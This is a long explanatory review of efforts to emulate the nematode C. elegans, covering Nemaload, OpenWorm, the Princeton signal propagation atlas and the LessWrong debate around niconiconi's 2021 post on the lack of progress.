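# Three attempts to emulate the worm C. elegans: Nemaload, OpenWorm and Si elegans, and niconiconi's 2021 review

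## What niconiconi's post asked and what it found

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm, about a millimetre long, that lives in damp soil and rotting vegetation and feeds on bacteria. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s because he wanted an animal whose nervous system a laboratory could describe completely, down to each synapse (the contact through which one neuron affects another). According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, the fruit fly was too complex, with about 100,000 neurons, and the slime mould had no nervous system. The worm had around 300 neurons, the same cells in every individual, and a life cycle of three and a half days.

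White, Southgate and colleagues took 15 years to produce the description in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed them under an electron microscope and traced the neurons, mostly by hand, through some 8,000 prints. In the hermaphrodite, which fertilises its own eggs, they counted 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle. Their map of which neurons connect to which, now called a connectome, was the first for any animal.

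The map was careful. Emmons reports that when later researchers made the neurons glow in living worms and compared them with the map, they found a single tracing error. But the map does not depict any one worm. No series of slices covered a whole nervous system, so White and colleagues pieced together a "canonical" one from several animals, and for one stretch of the body they had to use a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* also describes a major gap in the map's connections for the ventral cord, the nerve bundle that drives crawling.

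Whole brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces how a particular nervous system works, closely enough to behave as it does. An upload is an emulation of one individual animal, including what that animal has learned. A generic worm model only simulates a typical *C. elegans*, without data from any individual. People who hope to emulate human brains care about the worm because the human brain, with around a hundred billion neurons, is so far out of reach that progress towards emulating it is hard to measure. The worm has 302 neurons, so computing power is no obstacle, and if anyone knows how to get from a nervous system to a working program, they ought to be able to show it here first. As recently as 2026, in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, the MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden and colleagues proposed the worm as the "practical test bed" for a first attempt.

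### Kaufman's review of 2011

In 2011 Jeff Kaufman, who writes online as jefftk, posted a literature review called *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality, AI and the future. The worm's connectome had been available for 25 years, and Kaufman asked whether somebody should have uploaded a nematode by then. He found three projects that had tried to put together a complete simulation.

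NemaSys, a project at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, planned to model the worm's body, all its senses, and every neuron and synapse. Its researchers published models of how worms follow chemical gradients, but Kaufman found no paper on the full simulation and could not tell whether anyone had funded it. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and two colleagues announced the Perfect C. elegans Project in an initial report, *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998). Their goal was a complete synthetic model of the worm's cellular structure and function. Kaufman found nothing later from the project.

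The third project, Virtual C. elegans at Hiroshima University, produced a simulated worm that backed away when touched on the head. Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake, in *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans*, modelled only the response to gentle touch. Nobody knew how strongly each neuron acted on the next, so the group used a learning algorithm to find values that made the worm back away. Kaufman, in a blog version of the review, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), called this step "kind of cheating". That criticism is fair if the goal is emulation, because the values were chosen to produce the right behaviour, so the behaviour isn't evidence that they match the real worm's.

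The LessWrong version ends with the estimate that human emulation is "probably hundreds of years" away. Asked for the reasoning, Kaufman gave a sum. The worm had taken 25 years and might take ten more. Simulating it might be a hundredth of the discovery needed for a person, and early success might draw in enough people to speed the work up tenfold:

(100 ÷ 10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years.

In the blog version, Kaufman counted from the first simulation projects instead of from the connectome, which turned 25 years into 15 and the total into 250. He also softened his conclusion, saying he believed nobody would upload a human "in this century", with huge uncertainties. The estimate is not worth much, because moving the starting date removes a hundred years and the factors of 100 and 10 are guesses. One reader objected that the Human Genome Project had also moved slowly until the methods were ready.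 Kaufman answered that the worm's methods would not carry over, since worms are transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once, and do not learn very much, but he conceded that this was not strong evidence. The forecast of ten years for a worm could be tested soonest.

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that data on how the worm's neurons and synapses function were so limited that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. Stephen Larson, who coordinated a new worm simulation called OpenWorm, replied that the retina had no connectome and no agreed list of cell types, and that experiments on it cost far more. He argued for starting at once, because a simulation shows exactly which measurements are missing. Both accepted that important data were missing, but they disagreed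 about whether to build a simulation before having them.

### The post of 2021 and its three updates

On 1 October 2021, shortly before Kaufman's ten years were up, a LessWrong user called niconiconi published their first post on the site, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. In it, niconiconi asked Kaufman's question again and applied it to two projects that had come up in the comments on the 2011 review. OpenWorm aimed to build an open-source simulation of the whole animal. David Dalrymple's work at MIT, later named Nemaload, aimed to measure how neurons affect one another in a living worm by stimulating and recording them with light.

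niconiconi concluded that neither project had made significant progress or had a working simulation that resembled a worm's behaviour. The evidence was thin. For OpenWorm, niconiconi relied on a 2015 interview in which Larson said the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way there, and for Dalrymple, on a search that turned up no breakthrough and on Dalrymple's departure from the project in 2012. niconiconi closed with Kaufman's "probably hundreds of years", quoting the LessWrong version rather than the milder one that replaced it. niconiconi also made a smaller mistake, regretting that nobody had recorded Dalrymple's forecasts of success on PredictionBook, a site for logging predictions, when the 2011 thread links to both entries.

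niconiconi does not mention Si elegans, a project the European Union funded in the same decade to reproduce the worm's nervous system in hardware. A review of the decade's attempts should have covered it.

The post is useful because niconiconi then asked what had gone wrong and added the answers as they came in. In the first update, niconiconi summarises a 2014 post by Kaufman on why the wiring is not enough, adds Dalrymple's remark that the project had lacked money, and concludes that the necessary recording technology was undeveloped and unfunded. The second update reports that Dalrymple gave a talk on the difficulties at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2020. According to someone who attended, Dalrymple thought the technology could in theory be built but that nobody was interested in it. The third update, added within a week of publication, links to comments by insiders,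 including Dalrymple, and to a list of recent work, with the remark that things were "getting better now".

The post has "No Progress" in its title, but it soon included a pointer to progress. One commenter corrected the title directly, describing a simulation from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. The method is crude, but the simulated worm did turn round when it bumped into walls. The commenter called this "very small amounts of progress", which is a better summary than the title.

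### Why the wiring is not enough

*We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (Kaufman, 2014) replied to news stories that scientists had uploaded a worm into a robot, and used a simple model of a neuron to explain what was missing. In this model, each connection has a synaptic weight, which is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. The stronger the effect, the larger the weight's magnitude. A neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. The connectome gives neither the weights nor the thresholds. Emmons notes that the electron micrographs do not even show whether a chemical connection excites or inhibits.

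A small invented circuit shows how much this leaves undetermined. A touch-sensitive neuron in the head connects to a motor neuron both directly and through an intermediate neuron. When the motor neuron fires, the worm backs up; otherwise it keeps crawling forward. The direct connection has a weight of +1, and a touch always makes the intermediate neuron fire. Whether a touch makes the worm back up then depends on the weight of the intermediate neuron's connection to the motor neuron and on the motor neuron's threshold.

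| Weight of in-between neuron on motor neuron | Threshold of motor neuron | Sum of inputs after a touch | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | crawls on |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | backs away |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | backs away |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | crawls on |

All four worms in the table have the same connectome. Changing one sign from the first row to the second reverses the worm's behaviour. Knowing all the signs would still not be enough to predict behaviour, because the worms in the first and third rows have the same signs but behave differently.

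Worms can learn and remember, though Brenner once told a colleague that he did not think they did. A worm can learn that a certain temperature goes with food and then seek out that temperature. Kaufman argues that because it grows no new neurons or connections to do this, it must be changing its weights, which moves it from one row of the table to another. The simulations that existed in 2014 could not learn because their weights were fixed. None of them had taken its weights from a real worm, so none was an upload of a real worm. As far as Kaufman could tell, every weight in the robot covered in the news was +1 or −1.

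Kaufman also proposed a test for whether an emulation had succeeded. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in another. They would then scan and simulate both groups and present a simulated version of the stimulus. If the simulated worms differed as the living ones did, the scan would have captured something the animals learned. A generic worm model, however lifelike, could not pass because it would respond the same way for both groups. Kaufman also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn in the same way.

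niconiconi quoted this test to a reader who had asked how anybody would check a program that claimed to be a perfect worm. Another reader pointed to an existing experiment that supplies half of it: researchers had trained worms to react to a smell, frozen them and revived them, and the worms still remembered. A preserved worm therefore still holds the information that a scanner would have to find. Nobody in 2021 had the scanner. One more commenter warned that a "weight" might be too simple a thing to look for, since the strength of a real synapse varies with its recent activity and with the chemicals around it.

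### Two objections

J Thomas Moros objected in the comments that the post conflates simulating a worm with uploading one. Uploading means reading the weights and thresholds of one individual, across about 7,000 synapses. The worm need not be alive for this, but Moros knew of no research programme that was trying to do it, and was not surprised that nobody had succeeded. Simulating needs only an accurate model of a typical worm, including how it learns. If such a model came to behave as real worms do in a realistic environment, that would largely make the case for emulation, and reading out an individual would become an engineering problem. On this view, the failure to simulate a worm is more surprising than the failure to upload one.

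Moros is right that niconiconi treated two complaints as one: that the projects lacked a lifelike simulation, and that nobody could "upload" a nematode. niconiconi's verdict still holds, because neither project had produced even a lifelike simulation. But the two problems are less separate than Moros suggests, since even a model of a typical worm needs typical connection strengths, which have to be measured or estimated. OpenWorm's own documentation says that measuring them probably requires live animals and techniques that are only now emerging or do not yet exist. It describes an attempt to compute them with a genetic algorithm instead, the same shortcut the Hiroshima group took.

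Josh Jacobson objected to the post's tone, which treats emulation as something to hope for. He doubted that most LessWrong readers agreed, and suggested that the lack of progress "may be a quite good thing". This puzzled niconiconi, who remembered people discussing transhumanism freely on the site and asked whether its culture had shifted towards AI safety. Another reader answered that uploading could protect people from most causes of death, and might reduce or increase the danger from AI depending on how it was done. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't address niconiconi's factual question, but it explains the worry about success more fully. It argues that a finished human emulation would help humanity, but that a project that got only part of the way would mostly give AI developers new capabilities.

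### Reception

The post gathered a hundred upvotes within days, and LessWrong's moderators curated it, which brought it a much larger audience. It then went into the site's review of the best posts of 2021. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* places it 46th of the 149 posts that received at least one review, and *Prizes for the 2021 Review* records an honourable mention and $100. One reviewer praised niconiconi's willingness to revise but thought the post taught little about forecasting in general.

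niconiconi replied in March 2023 that it had never been meant to. The post was a review of one research field and a request for information, and as a request it had worked. niconiconi admitted that the research behind the first version was incomplete, having missed both Kaufman's 2014 post and the account of the 2020 talk, though *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* and the workshop report were both on LessWrong already, and said that more patience would have been in order had a wide readership seemed likely. The same comment describes Kaufman as the lead researcher of one of the projects, who had answered questions in person. That is a mix-up. Kaufman reviewed other people's work, and the project leader who came to the thread to explain what had happened was Dalrymple.

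## Nemaload: recording and stimulating a living worm's neurons

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, explained in the comments on Kaufman's 2011 review why he was attempting something others had failed at. He thought they had relied on the wrong data. He compared a connectome, which people tend to think of as the brain's circuit diagram, to a circuit diagram with every component symbol erased and only the wires left. Someone with such a diagram of a radio could see that two points were connected, but not whether a resistor or a battery belonged between them, so they couldn't build the radio.

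Dalrymple wanted to find the missing components by experimenting on a living animal. The project's name, Nemaload, is short for "nematode upload". 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple Update On Project NEMALOAD* (2013) preserves the project website's reasoning that to learn how one neuron affects another, you have to activate the first and watch what happens.

### The method

The worm would need two kinds of foreign gene. One makes a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters an active neuron, so that a camera can follow the neuron's activity (calcium imaging). The other makes neurons respond to light, so that a beam can switch them on or off (optogenetics). Biologists first put these light-sensitive proteins into *C. elegans* in 2005. The worm suits both techniques because it is transparent and easy to modify genetically. Dalrymple also listed difficulties: the worm's body acts as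 a cylindrical lens, its neurons lie at different depths, and its nervous system has little symmetry to help tell them apart.

An experimenter would then aim light at a single neuron. Dalrymple proposed two-photon excitation, in which the protein reacts only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same time. That happens only where the beam is most tightly focused, so the light would not activate the protein in neurons above and below the target. Meanwhile, a microscope would record all the other neurons to show which became more or less active, how strongly and after what delay.

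After thousands of such trials, a statistical program would fit a functional model, meaning one based on how neurons respond when others are stimulated and not only on their wiring. The program would also run during the experiment, using the results so far to choose the next stimulus. Dalrymple wanted this because there are too many possible stimuli to test them all. With 302 neurons, there are 302 ways to stimulate one, 45,451 ways to stimulate two together and about 4.5 million ways to stimulate three. It is therefore more useful to test the stimuli whose effects the model predicts worst.

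In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012), he expected the finished worm simulation to run in real time on a laptop, with the graphics and physics taking more than five times as much computation as the nervous system. He thought it would give an upper limit on the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, accurate to within a factor of ten or a hundred. He also predicted that sceptics would adjust their arguments, for instance by pointing out that the worm's neurons do not fire in spikes as ours do.

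To show that an upload worked, Dalrymple planned to check it against a list of the worm's stereotyped behaviours. His final goal, as he described it in 2021, was to pass a harder test, essentially Kaufman's, with two differently trained groups of worms.

### The forecasts

In 2011, Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. When another reader asked for a more precise forecast, he gave probabilities that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist by two dates. A third reader, who knew how optimistic doctoral students are in their first years, made a pessimistic forecast.

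The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple: complete simulation by 8 June 2014 | 76% | did not happen | 0.76² = 0.578 |
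| Dalrymple: complete simulation by 1 January 2020 | 99.8% | did not happen | 0.998² = 0.996 |
| Another reader: no emulation by 2015 | 90% | correct | 0.1² = 0.01 |

Dalrymple's average is 0.79, roughly three times as bad as tossing a coin. The two misses overlap, since a simulation finished by 2014 would still have existed in 2020, but the later forecast, which amounts to odds of 499 to 1, is terrible on its own.

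He had declined to define "complete", saying he would know success when the result felt satisfying to him. The forecasts were still wrong, because nothing came close by either date. A later commenter noted that both PredictionBook entries had been judged wrong.

Readers challenged the 99.8% at once, and one asked to bet at those odds. Dalrymple divided the remaining 0.2% into 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience, up to the collapse of civilisation, and 0.16% for the problem being hard enough to take eight years. He agreed that this was probably the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about the fallacy did not make it go away. He did not account for the money running out or everybody turning to other work. In 2021, he said that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, but even more overconfident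 that people would keep working on it.

### How far the project got

niconiconi had Dalrymple leaving in 2012, but the work went on for longer. In April of that year davidad was doing coursework and laboratory training for a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard, and uploading a worm was still the plan for the thesis. By July 2013 Dalrymple was an independent scientist with money from the Thiel Foundation, and was demonstrating the project's software, as 33rd Square reported. Project Nemaload, on its page at the code-sharing site GitHub, gives its dates as "circa 2011–2013". Most of its code dates from the second half of 2013, and the last change from 30 April 2014. niconiconi may have confused leaving a university with leaving the project.

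The software Dalrymple demonstrated was a web-based viewer. Its documentation, Project Nemaload's *NEMASHOW*, describes about 30 gigabytes of raw microscope data. Some of it came from a light-field microscope, which captures the worm from many angles at once so that software can work out depth. The rest came from a laser that scanned through the worm to build a three-dimensional picture, a method the team still called experimental. 33rd Square wrote that the viewer showed the worms' neural activity, but according to the documentation, the team was still looking for ways to capture that activity in three dimensions, and users were to treat the neuron positions on screen as "just a demo".

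Other programs were meant to find the worm's posture in an image and extract signals from the recordings. There was also a toy network of artificial neurons for practising model fitting. The list of recently updated code includes nothing for aiming light at chosen neurons. Nemaload took pictures of worms and prepared to analyse them, but there is no sign that it ever achieved the method's purpose of stimulating one neuron and recording the rest.

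The light-field approach worked for Ed Boyden's group at MIT, which used it to record neural activity in the worm in three dimensions. MIT News (2014) reported the result in the month after Nemaload's last update.

### Money and careers

Dalrymple estimated that completing Nemaload would cost about $1 million. Google co-founder Larry Page gave on the order of $10,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave on the order of $100,000 before losing interest. Together they gave about a tenth of the estimated cost. Dalrymple later wrote that with a million dollars at the start, he would not have had to cancel the project when he did.

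With a million dollars he would have got further, but it is doubtful that he would have produced an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of the early worm projects largely to immature technology. Large-scale recording was at an early stage, and nobody could reliably track individual neurons in a moving worm. His budget may also have been too low, since he underestimated how long the work would take, expecting it to need only two or three years.

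Nobody else picked up the idea, and lack of money does not explain why. Dalrymple guessed that from 2014 to 2017, the occasional undergraduate intern looking into it for a month in Boyden's laboratory made up 3 to 8% of the world's effort. He was no longer involved by then and did not claim to know why so little was being done, but his best explanation was that the project was bad for an academic career, for three reasons.

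Nemaload needed advances in at least six specialities, including worm genetics, worm anatomy, optics, computer vision, mathematical modelling and the automatic design of experiments. Ambitious young scientists look for projects that need an advance in only one speciality, preferably their own.

The results would also have seemed minor. Even a complete success would mainly have shown that neural activity somehow encodes learned behaviour, which most neuroscientists already believe. A partial success would have been even less useful. A recording of half the neurons might reveal whether a worm was searching for food, but researchers can already tell that by watching the worm. Other laboratories would not have wanted the equipment either, because a biologist interested in a few neurons can make just those neurons glow and hold the worm still while watching them.

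Finally, most money for the life sciences is meant to produce treatments for human disease, and the worm's nervous system is about as far from ours as one can get. Dalrymple compared Nemaload to landing on the Moon as practice for reaching another star. He admitted that a critic could just as well compare it to climbing a tree to reach the Moon.

By 2021 he thought the technical obstacles had shrunk, and he pointed to Michael Skuhersky, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory who was explicitly working towards the same goal. But he still couldn't find a publication that combined recording the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells.

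### The Princeton atlas

Ten months after niconiconi's post, a group at Princeton released an atlas of how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi, Sharma and colleagues switched on neurons one at a time with two-photon stimulation while recording calcium activity in the others. The final version, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, appeared in 2023.

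Every neuron in their worms carried a protein sensitive to purple light and a calcium indicator that could be read without activating that protein. Coloured labels let them identify each neuron. They held 113 worms still, awake, for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a light pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the rest. Across all the worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. At least 11% of those responses were inhibitory.

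For each response, Randi and colleagues also calculated a kernel, which describes how activity in the first neuron turns into activity in the second:

B(t) = ∫ k(s) · A(t − s) ds

A is the activity of the stimulated neuron, B is the activity of the responding neuron, and k(s) is how much A's activity s seconds ago affects B now. A kernel therefore gives the sign, strength and timing of A's influence on B, which are the component symbols missing from Dalrymple's diagram. But it covers all routes from A to B, including those through other neurons.

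The group then asked how much of this they could have predicted from the wiring. They built a model from the connectome, with weights taken from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, and stimulated the same neurons in the model. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other, as one would expect. But the model's overall R², where 1 is perfect agreement, was below 0, which is worse than guessing the same response for every pair. Next they fitted the weights and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the connectome. The agreement improved but remained poor.

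This goes further than Kaufman's argument that the weights are missing. If the map lacked only the weights, fitting them should have worked much better. The group acknowledges that some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond. But some of it comes from signals that do not travel through the mapped connections.

Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. To test their effect, the group repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing them. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it in normal worms set off strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not react. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. Across the head, the group found 53 pairs of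 neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, which they regard as a minimum. Biologists had usually thought that neuropeptides adjust a circuit's activity over minutes, but here they often acted within a second, about as fast as ordinary synapses, as The Transmitter reported.

The measured kernels were also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Anyone can try them in Princeton's *FunSim*, a web page where users activate a neuron and see how the others should respond. This is probably the closest anyone has come to what Dalrymple set out to make, but it covers only the head, has no body and does not learn.

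The atlas is also not an upload, because it averages over many animals. At one stimulus every 30 seconds for 40 minutes, a worm received at most 80, too few to stimulate each of the head's 188 neurons even once. The animals' responses also differed from trial to trial, sometimes even in sign. With their added genes, the worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

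The Princeton group's partial map was enough for a paper in *Nature*, although Dalrymple, in his account of academic careers, had expected partial progress to be scientifically dull. It might have been dull as a step towards an upload, but Randi and colleagues used much the same method to study how a brain's structure relates to its function, a question neuroscientists already cared about.

### Plans to finish the job

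Most proposals since then are for the same experiment on a far larger scale. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and 26 co-authors, including Skuhersky, propose treating every neuron as a function that turns inputs into an output, measuring all the functions and joining them into a model that behaves like the worm. They estimate that a single apparatus running continuously could test 50,000 worms a year, and that the nervous system has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons to test. That rate allows ten and a half minutes per worm. At Princeton's pace, it would give about a million stimulations a year, compared with at most about 9,000 in the atlas. A million is more than enough to test every pair but not all 4.5 million possible triples, so Dalrymple's idea of using the model to choose what to test would still be useful.

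A later version, *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, compares neurons to transistors: engineers who know how each transistor responds can simulate a chip running a program. Boyden and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording made a similar case in The Transmitter in October 2025, and added that data on wiring, molecules and activity must come from the same worm. Existing data come from different worms, so they are hard to combine. Boyden and Kording would stimulate and record a living worm's neurons, then map that animal's wiring and molecules. They would test the resulting model by disabling something, such as one type of ion channel, in both the model and a real worm. A series of such complete data sets might show how to infer a neuron's function from its structure, which uploading a preserved individual would require.

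Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* gives a more optimistic impression than the record supports. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the consortium had published neither a budget nor a funding proposal. They recommend a focused research organisation, which is set up to complete one large piece of engineering that suits neither a university laboratory nor a company, and note that nobody has founded one for the worm. Such an organisation would deal with Dalrymple's complaint about needing six specialities at once.

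Much of the equipment Dalrymple lacked now exists. Biologists can breed worms whose neurons both glow and respond to light, identify the neurons by colour, and stimulate one while recording most of the head. They can also record from worms that move freely, which mattered to Dalrymple because holding a worm still disturbs the states he wanted to capture. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one group followed about 150 head neurons in some 60 crawling worms.

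No large data set covers even 90% of the worm's neurons. Calcium signals are slow, and sensors that show voltage directly work only over small areas. The Princeton group chose its targets mostly at random and named the neurons by hand, whereas Dalrymple had imagined an automated system guided by its own model. The group stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas can't show what happens when two signals arrive together. No one has read out what an individual worm has learned and reproduced it in a simulation.

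Zanichelli and colleagues describe a set of neural networks, trained only on recordings from 284 worms, that could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the errors keep shrinking with more data as they have so far, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. That is a lot for today's laboratories, but the machine that Haspel and colleagues propose could record that many in about two months.

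Recent work also gives a more favourable view of the connectome than Dalrymple did. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* covers two 2025 preprints which found that the wiring looks little like the map of signals but can still help predict neural activity. *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, a 2026 physics talk from Princeton, reports that the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct cluster in both the wiring and the signalling networks, but that many other features of the two networks differ dramatically. Modellers have meanwhile begun to check their work against the atlas. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), researchers stimulated, one at a time, the simulated neurons that control crawling and compared the results with Princeton's measurements,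 a check that nobody could have run on a worm model in 2011.

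## OpenWorm: an open-source simulation of the whole animal

OpenWorm's founders wanted to build a simulation from what biologists had already published, whereas Dalrymple wanted new measurements from living worms first. In 2025 the magazine Asterisk traced the idea to 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a "new year's resolution: simulate the whole C.Elegans brain (302 neurons)!" Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience student in San Diego, noticed the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had put together a team.

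### Aim and organisation

In the long run, OpenWorm's members want a generic worm model with all 959 cells of the adult body. They started with crawling, for which they planned to simulate the 302 neurons and the 95 muscle cells of the body wall. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues thought a perfect simulation was not feasible (*OpenWorm*, 2014). They wanted a framework in which researchers could build a family of worm models, each with as much detail as a particular question needed.

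In the comments on Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation*, Larson defended building the framework before the data existed. He described whether a particular synapse excites or inhibits as a "known unknown", for which a programmer can put in a guess now and replace it when somebody measures the real value. He expected the worm to hold fewer "unknown unknowns" than any other animal because biologists had studied it so thoroughly. He also complained that laboratories were collecting worm data with no common model in mind, and thought they would do better to fill the gaps that a simulation exposed.

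Most OpenWorm contributors were volunteers. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported that the project had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding. It launched a browser-based worm viewer through a Kickstarter campaign in 2014 and became a non-profit foundation in the United States in 2016. Anyone could pick up a task, but nobody could hold the volunteers to a timetable, and a task could sit untouched for months until somebody with the right skills came along. By 2018 they had produced about 8.6 million lines of software across 63 code repositories.

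### How the parts fit together

OpenWorm generates its model of the nervous system with a program called c302 (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018, *c302*). A user chooses which neurons to include and how much detail to give them, from simple units that fire at a threshold to cells with realistic branches. The program writes out the network in NeuroML, a standard format for describing neurons, ion channels and synapses, so other researchers can run the same model in their own simulators.

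In the more detailed versions, each cell follows equations of the kind Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for the squid's giant nerve fibre in 1952:

C · dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ · (V − Eₖ)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. I is the current entering from other neurons or the experimenter. Each type of ion channel (a pore that lets charged atoms through the membrane) adds one term to the sum. For channel type k, gₖ is how easily current passes at that moment, and Eₖ is the voltage at which the flow stops. Channels open and close as the voltage changes, so gₖ changes too. Further equations describe how fast.

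To use these equations, a modeller has to know which channels a neuron has, how many of each, and how they respond to voltage. Biologists find this out by patch clamping, pressing a fine glass electrode against a cell and recording the current. Sarma and colleagues found such recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channel types. For the others, they planned to adapt data on related channels in other animals.

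So c302 had to rely on assumptions. In 2018 all its neurons shared one set of electrical properties and all its muscles shared another. By default, the strength of a connection was a fixed value multiplied by the number of contacts between the two cells. In one example, a single contact had a conductance of 0.01 nanosiemens and 13 contacts together had 0.13. The program treated a connection as inhibitory if the sending neuron used the chemical GABA and as excitatory if it did not.

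Sibernetic, a simulator for fluids and soft tissue, simulates the worm's body. It represents the worm and its surroundings as particles that push and pull on their neighbours, a method called smoothed particle hydrodynamics. According to OpenWorm's *NeuroMechanical Modeling*, it uses about 100,000 particles, with 50,000 for the liquid, 30,000 for the worm's skin, body wall and muscles, and 20,000 for the surface underneath. The nervous system controls the body through calcium. When a simulated muscle cell becomes active, its calcium level rises, and the software converts that level into a number between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the muscle pulls, as OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026) specifies.

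A third program, Geppetto, was supposed to run the neurons and the body together and display them in a web browser. Vella, Palyanov and colleagues announced this plan in *Integration of predictive-corrective incompressible SPH and Hodgkin-Huxley based models* (2013). OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* now lists Geppetto among the less active parts of the project, and users instead download a package that runs c302 and Sibernetic on their own computers.

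### One pass round the loop

In a living worm, a touch or a smell excites sensory neurons, which pass signals through interneurons to motor neurons. The motor neurons make muscles contract, which moves the body and changes what the worm senses next. Gleeson and colleagues simulated the part of this loop that produces forward crawling, using 39 neurons.

| Step in the living worm | In the 2018 crawling model | Measured or assumed |
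|---|---|---|
| A stimulus excites sensory neurons | Missing | – |
| Interneurons signal "forward" | Steady current into two interneurons, AVBL and AVBR | Recordings show these cells active in forward crawling; the current is a stand-in |
| A rhythm starts near the head | Timed pulses into two motor neurons and the head muscles | Assumed |
| The rhythm travels along the body | 37 motor neurons, with added links between neighbours | Wiring mostly measured; signs and equal weights assumed |
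| Muscles bend the body | Calcium in the muscles can drive Sibernetic | Muscle shapes and positions measured |
| Movement alters what the worm senses | Missing, except that the added links imitate stretch signals | Assumed |

The simulation ran for five seconds, and waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail as they do in a crawling worm. But Gleeson and colleagues had supplied the rhythm themselves and added extra links to support it. They say their choice of which synapses excite and which inhibit needs experimental testing. The model demonstrates the software well, but it is weak evidence about how a real worm crawls because the modellers put in by hand most of what needed explaining.

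### What the papers showed

The earlier papers have the same limitation. In 2012, Andrey Palyanov and three colleagues published a virtual worm that crawled forwards and backwards. It had a flexible body, muscles and part of the ventral nerve cord, and it moved when the researchers sent smooth, repeating waves of activity to groups of motor neurons.

By 2014 the project had a new body simulator, a NeuroML description of all 302 neurons and an early version of Geppetto. It had not yet connected them, and the neurons still lacked realistic membrane currents. Szigeti and colleagues spent much of their paper on how to judge a finished model. They planned software that would compare the simulated worm's speed, reversals and turns with a database of filmed worms. They also discussed a test proposed by the computer scientist David Harel, in which an expert chooses an experiment, receives unlabelled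 results from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to tell which is which. A generic worm model could pass this test but not Kaufman's, which depends on what particular animals have learned. Szigeti and colleagues did not plan to run Harel's test but offered technical help to anyone who would.

The project published several papers together in 2018. In *Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells*, Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson (2018) made the Sibernetic worm crawl and swim in surroundings of different viscosity by varying its pattern of muscle activity. Sarma and colleagues reported that c302's neurons could now drive the body's muscles but received no feedback from the body. They called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". They next aimed to simulate the reflex that makes a worm back away when someone taps its dish, which required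 a simulated worm that could sense the tap.

### The Lego robot and the "20 to 30 percent"

Larson's estimate that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way there comes from a January 2015 CNN story headlined "Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot", where it served as a correction to the headline. It fits what Szigeti and colleagues had written two months earlier about unconnected parts and unrealistic neurons. But Larson was measuring against "where we need to get", a standard nobody else can apply, and the figure was more than six years old when niconiconi relied on it.

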